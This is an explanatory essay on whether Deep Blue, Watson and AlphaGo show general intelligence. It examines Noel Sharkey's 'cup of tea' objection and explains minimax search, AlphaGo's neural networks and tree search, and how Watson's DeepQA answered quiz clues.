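# Whether narrow AI systems such as AlphaGo and Watson show general intelligence, and the objection that they cannot make you a cup of tea

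## What Noel Sharkey said about AlphaGo, and what narrow and general mean

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds the most territory wins. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had long regarded Go as the hardest of the classic board games for a machine. The result revived the question of whether a machine that beats the best humans at one demanding task has general intelligence or only a skill. The same question had come up over chess in 1997 and a television quiz in 2011. One popular answer is that such a machine can't be very intelligent, since it couldn't even make you a cup of tea.

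The tea example comes from Noel Sharkey. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report from March 2016, appeared after AlphaGo had won the match by taking the first three games. It included a comment by Sharkey on what the win meant for AI.

Sharkey, born in Belfast in 1948, is emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He took his doctorate in psychology and held posts in computer science, psychology and linguistics before moving to Sheffield. He has published widely on machine learning and was the founding editor of the journal *Connection Science*. The British public knows him better as the head judge of the television series *Robot Wars*. Since 2006 he has written mostly about the ethics of robots, and he chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a treaty against weapons that select and kill their targets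 without human involvement. Although he is sceptical about thinking machines and in 2009 voiced doubt that the mind is a computation at all, he knows how AI systems work.

People usually group three victories together in this debate. Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws, according to Computer Weekly's *AI*. Watson, an IBM question-answering system, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, over three days in February 2011, according to Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson’s Impact*. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, and the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that every game ended in a resignation.

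### What Sharkey wrote

Most of Sharkey's comment is history, and he sides with the programmers. He writes that games attracted AI researchers from the start because only smart people excel at them, and because a closed system with fixed rules suits a computer better than the real world does. He calls Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which learned by playing itself, an incredible achievement. Critics then said that chess was out of reach because it took intuition and creativity. When programs beat good amateurs in the 1970s, the critics pointed to grandmasters instead, and after Deep Blue they pointed to Go. Sharkey calls this moving the goalposts, and he thinks AlphaGo has left nowhere further to move them.

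Sharkey applies the phrase "brute force" only to Deep Blue. Brute-force search means choosing an action by examining a very large number of possible continuations, with little selection among them. Sharkey writes that Deep Blue won this way, going through millions of moves in seconds, whereas humans have limited memories and need to perceive patterns and think up creative strategies. He therefore does not count Deep Blue as the human-like intelligence that the founders of AI had hoped for.

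He says nearly the opposite about Go, which "will not yield to brute force" because the search would be too vast even for modern hardware. By his account, DeepMind's team used a mixture of strategies to make the search much smaller. They trained the program on 30 million expert moves and then had it play against itself millions of times.

Sharkey's comments on AlphaGo don't mention Watson, but he had written about it four years earlier in the BBC's *Alan Turing* (2012), an essay for Turing's centenary. There he imagines Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines can think, dancing for joy at Deep Blue's win and cheering in the wings for Watson's. He doesn't object to how either machine won. The criticism of Watson comes from Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, who calls its method a "statistical brute force approach" in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* (2017). Haigh adds that Watson's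 win showed how little being a quiz champion has to do with intelligence as most people understand it.

Near the end of his 2016 comment, Sharkey asks whether the result means that AI is now smarter than humans and will kill them, and answers that it certainly does not. He says AlphaGo does not care whether it wins, or even whether it plays, and "it certainly couldn't make you a cup of tea after the game". He then suggests that it might be better to worry about your job.

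Sharkey was calming a general audience, and his remark makes a modest claim. It is true as long as AlphaGo lacks so many ordinary human abilities that "smarter than us" describes it poorly. He can also make it without moving the goalposts, because he never denies that winning at Go was a real achievement.

Sharkey does not mention unfamiliar situations in the comment. He comes closest when he contrasts the real world with a closed system of fixed rules, but he drops the contrast after a sentence. He doesn't make the point in the Turing essay either. The argument now associated with him, that machines like AlphaGo fail because they can't cope with the unfamiliar, elaborates on what was close to a joke. It is more ambitious than the joke and deserves its own examination, whoever first made it.

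### Narrow and general, weak and strong

When John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, they had in mind a machine that behaves in ways people would call intelligent in a human. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo all meet that definition at their own tasks. The definition doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks a machine must handle, so the words "narrow" and "general" are used to describe that range.

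Narrow AI systems can do only the task, or small family of tasks, they were built or trained for. General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks, including new ones. A machine that has this ability at human level is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

Neither term measures how good a system is at any one thing. A ten-year-old would lose to all three machines at their own games but is far more general than any of them. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that Deep Blue and Watson can't play Go, and AlphaGo can't play chess or *Jeopardy!* even at a basic level. The words "or to learn to do" also matter, because a list of what someone can do today is a poor guide to how general they are. Most people can't play Go, but they could pick it up in an afternoon. With a machine, we can ask how general the finished program that played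 Lee is, or how general the learning method that produced it is, since its makers might apply that method to something else.

Writers often use "weak" and "strong" AI to mean narrow and general AI. TechRadar's *Why DeepMind's triumph over humanity should both excite and terrify you*, for example, classes AlphaGo as "narrow" or "weak" AI, as opposed to "strong" or "general" AI. But the philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms weak and strong AI in 1980, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. Later authors loosened it to the view that machines can act as if they were intelligent. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer running the right program really has a mind and understands things in the sense that a person does.

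Whether a machine has a mind and whether its intelligence is general are separate questions. A machine that could do any job a human can, but without understanding or experience, would be fully general, and Searle would still say that it had no mind. A program that truly understood chess but could do nothing else would be as narrow as Deep Blue, yet it would prove strong AI right. Sharkey's closing lines touch on both questions, since he says that AlphaGo doesn't care about winning, which concerns its mind, and that it can't make tea, which concerns the range of things it can do.

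### The tea objection as an argument

With those terms in place, the objection goes like this:

1. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo win by search within fixed rules.
2. Search of that kind cannot handle unfamiliar situations, meaning situations unlike those the system was built for or trained on.
3. General intelligence has to handle unfamiliar situations.
4. So Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo lack general intelligence.

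The first two premises are claims of fact. The third follows almost directly from the definition, since a wide range of tasks "including new ones" will include unfamiliar ones.

Premise 1 doesn't fit Watson well. TribLive's *Watson has serious limitations* groups Watson with Deep Blue as a machine that excels in a game with clear, rigid rules, but then says that people write *Jeopardy!* for other people and can easily adapt it. The quiz has a fixed format, but the content of its clues varies. Watson had to interpret questions in everyday language, which IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* presents as its main advance. It also looked through text for answers, which is "search" in a different sense from looking ahead through chess moves.

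The tea example is used as evidence for premise 2. Someone making tea in a house they have never visited must find the kettle, guess which cupboard holds the mugs and cope if the milk has run out, and no rulebook lists the legal moves. Robohub's *What is artificial intelligence or can machines think* (2018), a post with the slides of a talk at the York Festival of Ideas, uses the example in almost the same way. The speaker observed that computers had played expert chess for more than twenty years, yet still nobody could build a robot that would go into your kitchen and make you a cup of tea. It matters that the kitchen is yours, because a robot that its engineers had prepared for one particular kitchen would not have to cope with an unfamiliar one.

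The tea example is weak support for a claim about search, though. AlphaGo had no arms and no camera, and nobody had trained it on kitchens. Any of these would explain why it couldn't make tea, whatever method it used to pick its moves.

The argument also assumes that search within fixed rules is all these systems have. Without that assumption, they might handle unfamiliar situations even if such search fails in them. The assumption is easy to grant for Deep Blue but less obvious for a program that also learns. The conclusion covers only three particular machines, so someone could accept it and still think that a later system will be general, or that search will be part of a general system.

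In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), written within days of Kasparov's defeat, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who taught AI, argued that Deep Blue is unintelligent because it is so narrow. His argument does not depend on how Deep Blue searches. It can win a game of chess, but it cannot recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, and it cannot hold a conversation about the game. Since breadth seems to be the essence of intelligence, he concluded, Deep Blue deserves little credit for it. Sharkey made the same point nineteen years later with his remark about the cup of tea.

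Yet McDermott rejected the other argument commentators were making that week, that Deep Blue has no intelligence because it only searches "blindly". He replied that any real explanation of intelligence, in brains as much as in computers, will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. He called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent and said it knows a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area. His position shows that a person can accept the conclusion of the tea objection on grounds of breadth alone. The conclusion may therefore survive even if premise 1 or premise 2 is false, and the tea example arguably supports the short argument better than the long one.

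### Where DeepMind stood

The company that built AlphaGo did not dispute the conclusion. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, used the same terms as the critics. Robohub's *Google’s Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games* (2016) reports that he contrasted "narrow" AIs like Deep Blue with a general intelligence that would be more flexible and adaptive. *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* reports his complaint that Deep Blue's intelligence lay in its programmers. In a March 2016 interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, he said the programmers had distilled grandmasters' knowledge into rules, whereas AlphaGo had learned by practice and study.

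He did not go on to call AlphaGo general. DeepMind said in its write-up of the match, published that month on the blog of its owner, Google, that it was still a long way from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. It did say its methods were general. Google's *AlphaGo*, from January 2016, describes them as general-purpose and states a hope of extending them to real-world problems. This is compatible with everything O'Reilly says about the finished AlphaGo, since a general method can produce a very narrow program.

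The dispute is mostly about what the victories are evidence of. One reading is that the games require less general intelligence than people had supposed, since machines this limited can win them. Haigh reads Watson's win in this way. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016) also describes AlphaGo's achievement as relatively narrow, but concludes more gloomily that machines will probably replace people in any well-defined task. DeepMind took AlphaGo's win as a sign that its methods would carry over to problems outside games.

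Ten years on, Hassabis (2026) still holds that view in *From games to biology and beyond*. He places AlphaGo at the start of a path towards AGI and credits its approach with later results in mathematics and science, though he concedes that his company's scientific models are highly specialised. He writes that a truly general AI would have to understand the physical world. That is close to requiring it to make a cup of tea. He also writes that real creativity would mean inventing a game as deep as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new strategy within Go.

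## How Deep Blue and AlphaGo choose a move, and whether that is brute force

The tea objection starts from the claim that Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo win by search within fixed rules, and people who repeat this claim often mean brute-force search. Watson is a separate case, but Deep Blue and AlphaGo both look ahead through possible moves. They differ in how they decide which moves to look at and how they judge the positions they reach.

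*Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts that in 1950 Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, described two ways to make a computer play chess. A "Type A" or brute-force program considers every position that can arise within a given number of moves. A "Type B" program uses rules of thumb to choose a few promising lines and follows only those. Shannon thought Type A was hopelessly slow and Type B was closer to how experienced people play, and most early programmers took his advice. Then in the 1960s a Type A program from Moscow beat a Type B program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a nine-month match by telegraph. As computers got faster, more programmers switched to Type A.

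### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue generated every legal move from the position on the board, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on, producing a tree of possible games. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so the tree grows roughly 35 times larger with every turn. No machine can follow it to the end of the game, so Deep Blue had to stop somewhere and estimate how good each position it had reached was.

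The estimate came from Deep Blue's evaluation function, a formula that turned a position into a number by weighing up to 8,000 features. Some features were crude, such as which pieces each side still had, while others took chess knowledge. For example, a rook earned extra credit on a column with no pawns in its way, less when stuck behind an enemy pawn, and less still when facing a defended pawn. The IBM team set most of these features by hand with advice from grandmasters and, according to Hoekenga, adjusted the weights when practice games exposed a problem. In their slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, the designers said they aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus extra terms for every known weakness of chess computers.

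The program then worked backwards through the tree from these scores. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue, and that Deep Blue would always choose the move that was best for itself. This procedure, called minimax, gave each possible first move a value, and the program played the move with the highest value.

Much of the tree makes no difference to the answer, and a technique called alpha-beta pruning skips those parts. Suppose Deep Blue has found that move X leaves it slightly ahead even after the best reply. It then examines move Y, and the first reply it checks wins one of its rooks. It can drop Y at once, because the opponent needs only one good reply. Other replies might be harmless, but Y can't turn out better than X. Alpha-beta pruning finds the same value for the best move as a full search to the same depth, with less work.

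Alpha-beta pruning can greatly reduce the number of positions a program has to examine. At 35 legal moves a turn, three turns for each side produce 35⁶ final positions, or about 1.8 billion. Deep Blue examined an average of 200 million positions a second, so these would have taken it about nine seconds. A fourth turn each brings the total to about 2.3 trillion, which would take more than three hours. If the program looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts that total to about 3 million. No program orders its moves perfectly, but Deep Blue's chips generated captures before other moves because captures are often the moves that matter most.

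Deep Blue's speed came from 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. It also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions prepared by grandmasters, and a database of perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces, which Deep Blue never needed in the match.

Deep Blue's method was more complex than popular accounts suggest. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* compares it to guessing a neighbour's bank code by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. A guessed code can be checked at once, but Deep Blue's search almost never reached the end of a game, so it depended on the quality of its estimates, which contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. It also searched some lines, typically ones with forced replies, further than others. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the designers' own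 account, lists "a strong emphasis on search extensions" of this kind among the reasons for its success. Hoekenga's verdict that Deep Blue was largely a Type A machine with some Type B elements seems right.

### Why the same method fails in Go

DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Nature* about six weeks before the match with Lee. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 turns, while Go has about 250 and lasts about 150. That gives roughly 10¹²³ possible games of chess (35⁸⁰) and 10³⁶⁰ of Go (250¹⁵⁰).

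Searching all 10¹²³ games of chess is as impossible as searching all 10³⁶⁰ games of Go, so the difference between those totals does not by itself explain why Go was harder for computers. Deep Blue won at chess because it could stop after a few turns and rely on its evaluation function to judge the positions it had reached. Neither part of that method works in Go. Three turns for each side produce about 240 trillion positions, which Deep Blue at full speed would need two weeks to search without pruning, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for judging them.

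In chess, counting the pieces gives a useful estimate of who is ahead. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on its neighbours and sometimes on a fight on the other side of the board. According to the 2014 IEEE Spectrum article *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, human players weigh the strength of whole groups of stones and the territory they might surround. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told Scientific American that a little built-in knowledge is enough for a strong chess program but not for a strong Go program.

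Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's main designers, did not accept that brute force had reached its limit and wanted to apply it to Go, as Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reported. In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) argued from the history of chess. Early researchers had wanted programs to examine only the lines that a thinking person would find meaningful, but this selective approach "never really made progress" because, he said, people are extremely good at recognising patterns. Hsu's explanation has held up better than his proposal. If selective search failed because programs couldn't recognise patterns, a program that could might make it work.

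Go programmers had meanwhile got around the evaluation problem with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many quick games from it to the end, called rollouts, using more or less random moves, and counts how many each side wins. If Black wins 70 rollouts out of 100, the position is probably good for Black. The program records the results and runs more rollouts on moves that have done well so far. By 2015 the best programs of this kind played at the level of strong amateurs.

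### What AlphaGo learned before it played

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually until the outputs are close to the desired ones. AlphaGo's policy network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. Its value network takes in a position and gives a single number that estimates who will win.

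DeepMind trained the first policy network to predict strong human players' moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. The players held high ranks on the server, though Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, notes that they were amateurs. On positions held back from training, the best version of the network picked the human's actual move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the previous best result by another group. Predicting the exact move is hard because a typical position has 250 legal moves and often more than one good one.

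DeepMind did build some knowledge of Go into AlphaGo. The network's inputs include, for each point, how many empty points adjoin the group of stones there and whether a move would succeed in a "ladder", a common chasing sequence. When the network used only the board and the recent moves, its accuracy fell slightly, to 55.7%. So Hassabis's contrast between Deep Blue's programmed knowledge and AlphaGo's learned knowledge is broadly fair, with a small exception for features like the ladder.

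A network that predicts amateur moves will play like an amateur, so the next stage was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games in a day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made all the winner's moves a little more likely and all the loser's moves a little less likely. This feedback is very imprecise, because a winner also plays bad moves. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Hassabis says the difficulty is that a player makes a hundred or more moves, gets one result at the end, and can't tell which moves led to it. But over enough games, good moves turn up in wins more often than bad ones do. The retrained network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

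AlphaGo's policy network could also play without looking ahead, by drawing each move from its own probabilities. In this mode it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest freely available Go program, which searched using 100,000 simulations for every move. This result suggests that AlphaGo's skill did not come entirely from search.

DeepMind trained the value network last. Its first attempt used complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same final result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its average error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. The errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

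### How AlphaGo decides where to look

During a game AlphaGo builds its search tree through thousands of simulations. Each one goes through four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing at each point the move with the highest score under a rule explained below.
2. When it comes to the edge of the tree, it may add a new position, and the policy network gives each move available there a probability.
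3. It evaluates the position at the edge in two ways, with the value network and with one fast rollout to the end of the game, and averages the two.
4. It passes the result back up the tree and updates the record of every move along the way.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often in its search. Silver and colleagues preferred this to choosing the move with the best average result, because a few outliers can distort an average.

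The rule in the first step does most of the selecting. In simplified form, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result of the simulations through the move so far, here on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that look plausible but that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

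If a position has three candidate moves and 100 total visits, and c is 1, then the square root of the total visits is 10 and the scores are as follows.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The program explores C next, even though C has the worst average and the lowest probability, because the bonus is larger when a move's average rests on so few visits, and C has had only one. If the new simulation also comes out at 0.20, C's score drops to about 0.54 and the search goes back to B. If it is a clear win instead, C's average rises to 0.60 and its score to about 0.94, so the search stays with C to test whether the result holds up. If time had run out at 100 visits, AlphaGo would have played A.

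This search is far from exhaustive. Even at one visit per move, 100 visits would cover fewer than half of the 250 legal moves and none of the replies to them. Here A, which the policy network favoured and which has done well, has received 80 of the 100 visits.

The rule also takes a risk that Deep Blue's pruning does not. Alpha-beta pruning skips a line only when that line cannot affect the answer, while AlphaGo neglects moves that probably don't matter and can be wrong about them. Lee's only win came after he played a move that the policy network had rated at 1 in 10,000. The bonus reduces this risk somewhat, because it makes a neglected move gradually more attractive as the total number of visits grows.

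The policy network trained on human games guided the search better than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-trained network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. The self-trained network was still used to generate the games from which the value network learned.

### How well it played, and which parts mattered

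In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against the strongest commercial and free Go programs, with five seconds per move. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the best of those programs, when Crazy Stone was given four free moves at the start. A larger version of AlphaGo spread over many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time.

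In October 2015 the larger version played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. Five months later an improved version won the match with Lee 4–1.

The *Nature* paper also reports how well the program played when DeepMind removed parts of it. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Crazy Stone was rated 1929 on this scale.

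| Version of AlphaGo (single machine) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with policy network, value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Search without the value network | 2416 |
| Search without rollouts | 2177 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Search with rollouts, no neural networks | 1457 |

In the last two rows, search without the networks and a network without search were about equally strong, and either would have lost nearly every game to the full program. The first premise is therefore right that AlphaGo needed search to win, but it leaves out that the search was only that good because of what the networks had learned.

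### Move 37

The best-known evidence that AlphaGo did something other than brute force is the 37th move of its second game against Lee. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) dates the game to 10 March 2016 and mentions several creative moves that surprised the expert commentators. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing black, left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone elsewhere, just beneath a lone white stone. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quotes Wired's description of it as a move that might have made sense in another situation but that nobody expected at that point. AlphaGo won the game. Lee later said that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities until he saw this move, and that it was surely creative.

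The policy network had not favoured the move. Google used the network trained on human games to estimate the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In the simplified rule, a move with that probability and no visits gets a bonus of 0.001 after 100 visits in all, compared with 0.50 for move C in the example. The real program ran far more simulations and used a larger c, so it did occasionally simulate very unlikely moves. But occasional simulations aren't enough to make a move the most visited one. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low P. The simulations through it must have kept coming out well.

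In a passage quoted in The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017), Wired argued that the move proved AlphaGo was not "cranking through a brute-force predictive algorithm", and that it understood the game or at least mimicked understanding perfectly. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than copy its human examples, since the network trained to imitate people gave the move a very low probability. It is weak evidence against search, because AlphaGo found the move by looking ahead and chose it despite that low probability. Learning still played a large part, because the value network, which helped score the simulations used in the search, had learned from self-play.

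Experts' surprise at a move is not a reliable guide to how the machine chose it. In the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it, as chess computers usually did. Deep Blue left the pawn and continued its attack. Hoekenga reports that onlookers found this eerily human, and Kasparov came to suspect that a person had interfered. The move came from a very large search and a hand-built formula, without learned networks like AlphaGo's.

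### How far "brute force" fits

It is fair to call Deep Blue's method brute force. Its strength came mainly from examining a vast number of continuations, and it was much less selective than a human player. Alpha-beta pruning doesn't change that, since it saves work without judging which moves look promising. The search extensions and the 8,000 features do count against the label, and critics who leave them out make the machine sound cruder than it was.

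AlphaGo does not use brute force, at least if brute force means search with little selection. Silver and colleagues report that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and compensated by choosing them more intelligently and judging them more precisely. They add that this is "perhaps closer to how humans play". Research on chess players gives the comparison some support. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that grandmasters considered better possibilities than players a level or two below them, but no more of them.

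AlphaGo's likeness to human players is limited, though. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, some 3,000 times fewer than Deep Blue but 30,000 times more than the two a second that Schaeffer attributes to Kasparov. Each of AlphaGo's evaluations also took much more computation than one of Deep Blue's, so a count of positions understates how much computation its search used. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes the hardware as powerful but fairly standard, with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, but that was the single-machine version. The version that played Fan used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors.

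The premise refers only to search within fixed rules, and worded that way it still partly holds for AlphaGo. Every simulation requires exact rules for which moves are legal, how each move changes the board, and who has won at the end. DeepMind supplied these rules, so AlphaGo did not have to discover them.

A critic can also reply that AlphaGo still uses brute force, but in training instead of during the game. Hassabis said in the same March 2016 interview that AlphaGo needed little hardware to play but a lot to train. The three main stages of training took about three weeks, a day and a week, each on 50 graphics processors. The value network alone required 30 million games of self-play, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 8,000 years.

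This accurately describes the effort involved. It would also show that AlphaGo wins by brute force if training had stored the right answer for every position, but that is impossible because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible board positions. Beyond the opening, nearly every position in a real match is new to the program. The first value network relied on memorization, so it did badly on new games. The version that DeepMind kept had to learn something that carried over from one position to another. The reply still holds as an objection about efficiency. AlphaGo needed vastly more practice than any human champion, and a method that needs so much practice is hard to use for tasks where nobody can generate millions of examples.

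## How Watson answered quiz questions, and how it fared in medicine

Deep Blue and AlphaGo looked ahead through legal moves, but a quiz clue has none, so Watson needed a different method. On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants see a clue worded as a statement and must reply with a question, such as "What is Chicago?" They have about three seconds to decide whether to press a buzzer, and the first to press it gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue that everyone must answer after placing a bet.

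IBM called Watson's question-answering software DeepQA. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes it as combining more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing the evidence for them. IBM loaded it in advance with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news stories and literary works, then added related passages from the web. Watson had no internet connection while it played.

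### One clue from start to finish

One of the paper's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned.

DeepQA starts by analysing the clue's grammar and looking for a word that gives the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. The Nixon clue has only "he", so the program has to infer the type from context, as it does for about 12% of clues. It also marks "he" as the word that the right answer could replace to produce a true statement. Some clues need splitting up. To work out which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States lies farthest north, the program first had to identify the four countries.

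In the second stage, the program produces candidate answers by running several kinds of search over its stored text and pulling names, titles and phrases from the results. It collects many candidates because later stages cannot recover an answer that this one misses. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick check then reduces several hundred candidates to roughly 100.

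DeepQA next gathers evidence for each remaining candidate by adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue and searching again. For Nixon, this search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974".

Watson then uses more than 50 scoring methods to judge the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, giving more weight to rare words. Another measures the longest stretches that match. These two methods give Ford almost the same score as Nixon because the sentence contains both names. A third method compares who did what to whom. The correct answer is the person who was pardoned, which in the sentence is Nixon, so Ford scores lower.

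Other scorers check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest border, simple text search ranked Bolivia above Argentina because a border dispute had often put Bolivia in the news. Geographical data and better-matching passages moved Argentina ahead.

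In the last stage, DeepQA merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then weights the scores and combines them into one confidence. A learning program set the weights by using old clues with known answers to find which scores tended to go with right answers. Suppose, for illustration, that word overlap and matching stretches each have a weight of 1 and the who-did-what score has a weight of 3. If Nixon scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, his total is 4.4. Ford, with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, gets 2.3. If 90% of past candidates with totals near 4.4 were correct, the confidence in Nixon is 90%.

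Watson buzzed only if its confidence was above a threshold. If it had probability p of being right on a clue worth v dollars, buzzing gained it pv − (1 − p)v on average, or (2p − 1)v, which is positive only when p is above one half. The real threshold also depended on the state of the game, since a player who is far behind should take more risks.

All this took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds.

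### How often it was right

Because players can stay silent, the share of all clues a system gets right does not fully describe how well it plays. Ferrucci and colleagues therefore report two figures: the share of clues it attempts, and its precision, the share of those attempts that are correct. Suppose a system can answer 40 clues in 100. If its confidence scores are useless, its precision will be 40% however few clues it attempts. If the scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it can attempt 50 clues and get 40 right, a precision of 80%.

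IBM first tried PIQUANT, one of the best systems of its day, which a four-person team had been developing for six years. After four weeks of adaptation, it still did badly on *Jeopardy!* clues.

| Player | Clues attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, its most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
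| Typical human winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 2004 winning streak | 62% | 92% |

Between 2008 and 2010, Watson's wrong answers per 100 clues fell from about 21 to about 10, with the same number of attempts. The human figures are not directly comparable, because people could answer only when they beat two opponents to the buzzer, while IBM tested Watson without opponents. Jennings may well have known many answers he never got to give. The 2010 version of Watson won 64% of its practice games against former contestants.

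### The match in 2011

IBM recorded the match a month before the broadcast, at its research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. After the first of three episodes, Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 and Jennings had $2,000. Watson pulled far ahead in the second. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

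Some of that margin came from the buzzer. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* explains that Watson received each clue as a text file as it appeared on the screen. When an electronic signal showed that buzzing was allowed, Watson pressed the button with a mechanical finger. It could do this in 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high. People can match that only by anticipating the signal, and the game locks them out for about a quarter of a second if they press too soon. Watson buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round. Rutter and Jennings did not call this unfair, and Rutter pointed out that he had beaten it a couple of times.

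The scores therefore overstate how much better Watson was at finding answers. IBM's researchers also told Markoff that Jennings could have kept the result open until the last clue by winning one more of the hidden squares that let a player bet. The tests on thousands of past clues are better evidence of Watson's ability than two televised games.

### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson's best-known mistake came in Final Jeopardy at the end of the second episode. The category was "U.S. Cities", and contestants had to name a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" Both human players correctly answered Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway.

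DeepQA, Watson's software, could check whether a city was in the right region. Ferrucci and colleagues describe a scorer that favours Beijing over Sydney when a clue asks for an Asian city. The scorer had little effect on the Toronto answer because "U.S." appeared only in the category name. Eric Nyberg, who worked on the project, instead said that a person would have discarded Toronto as a Canadian city but that Watson did not have that kind of comparative knowledge.

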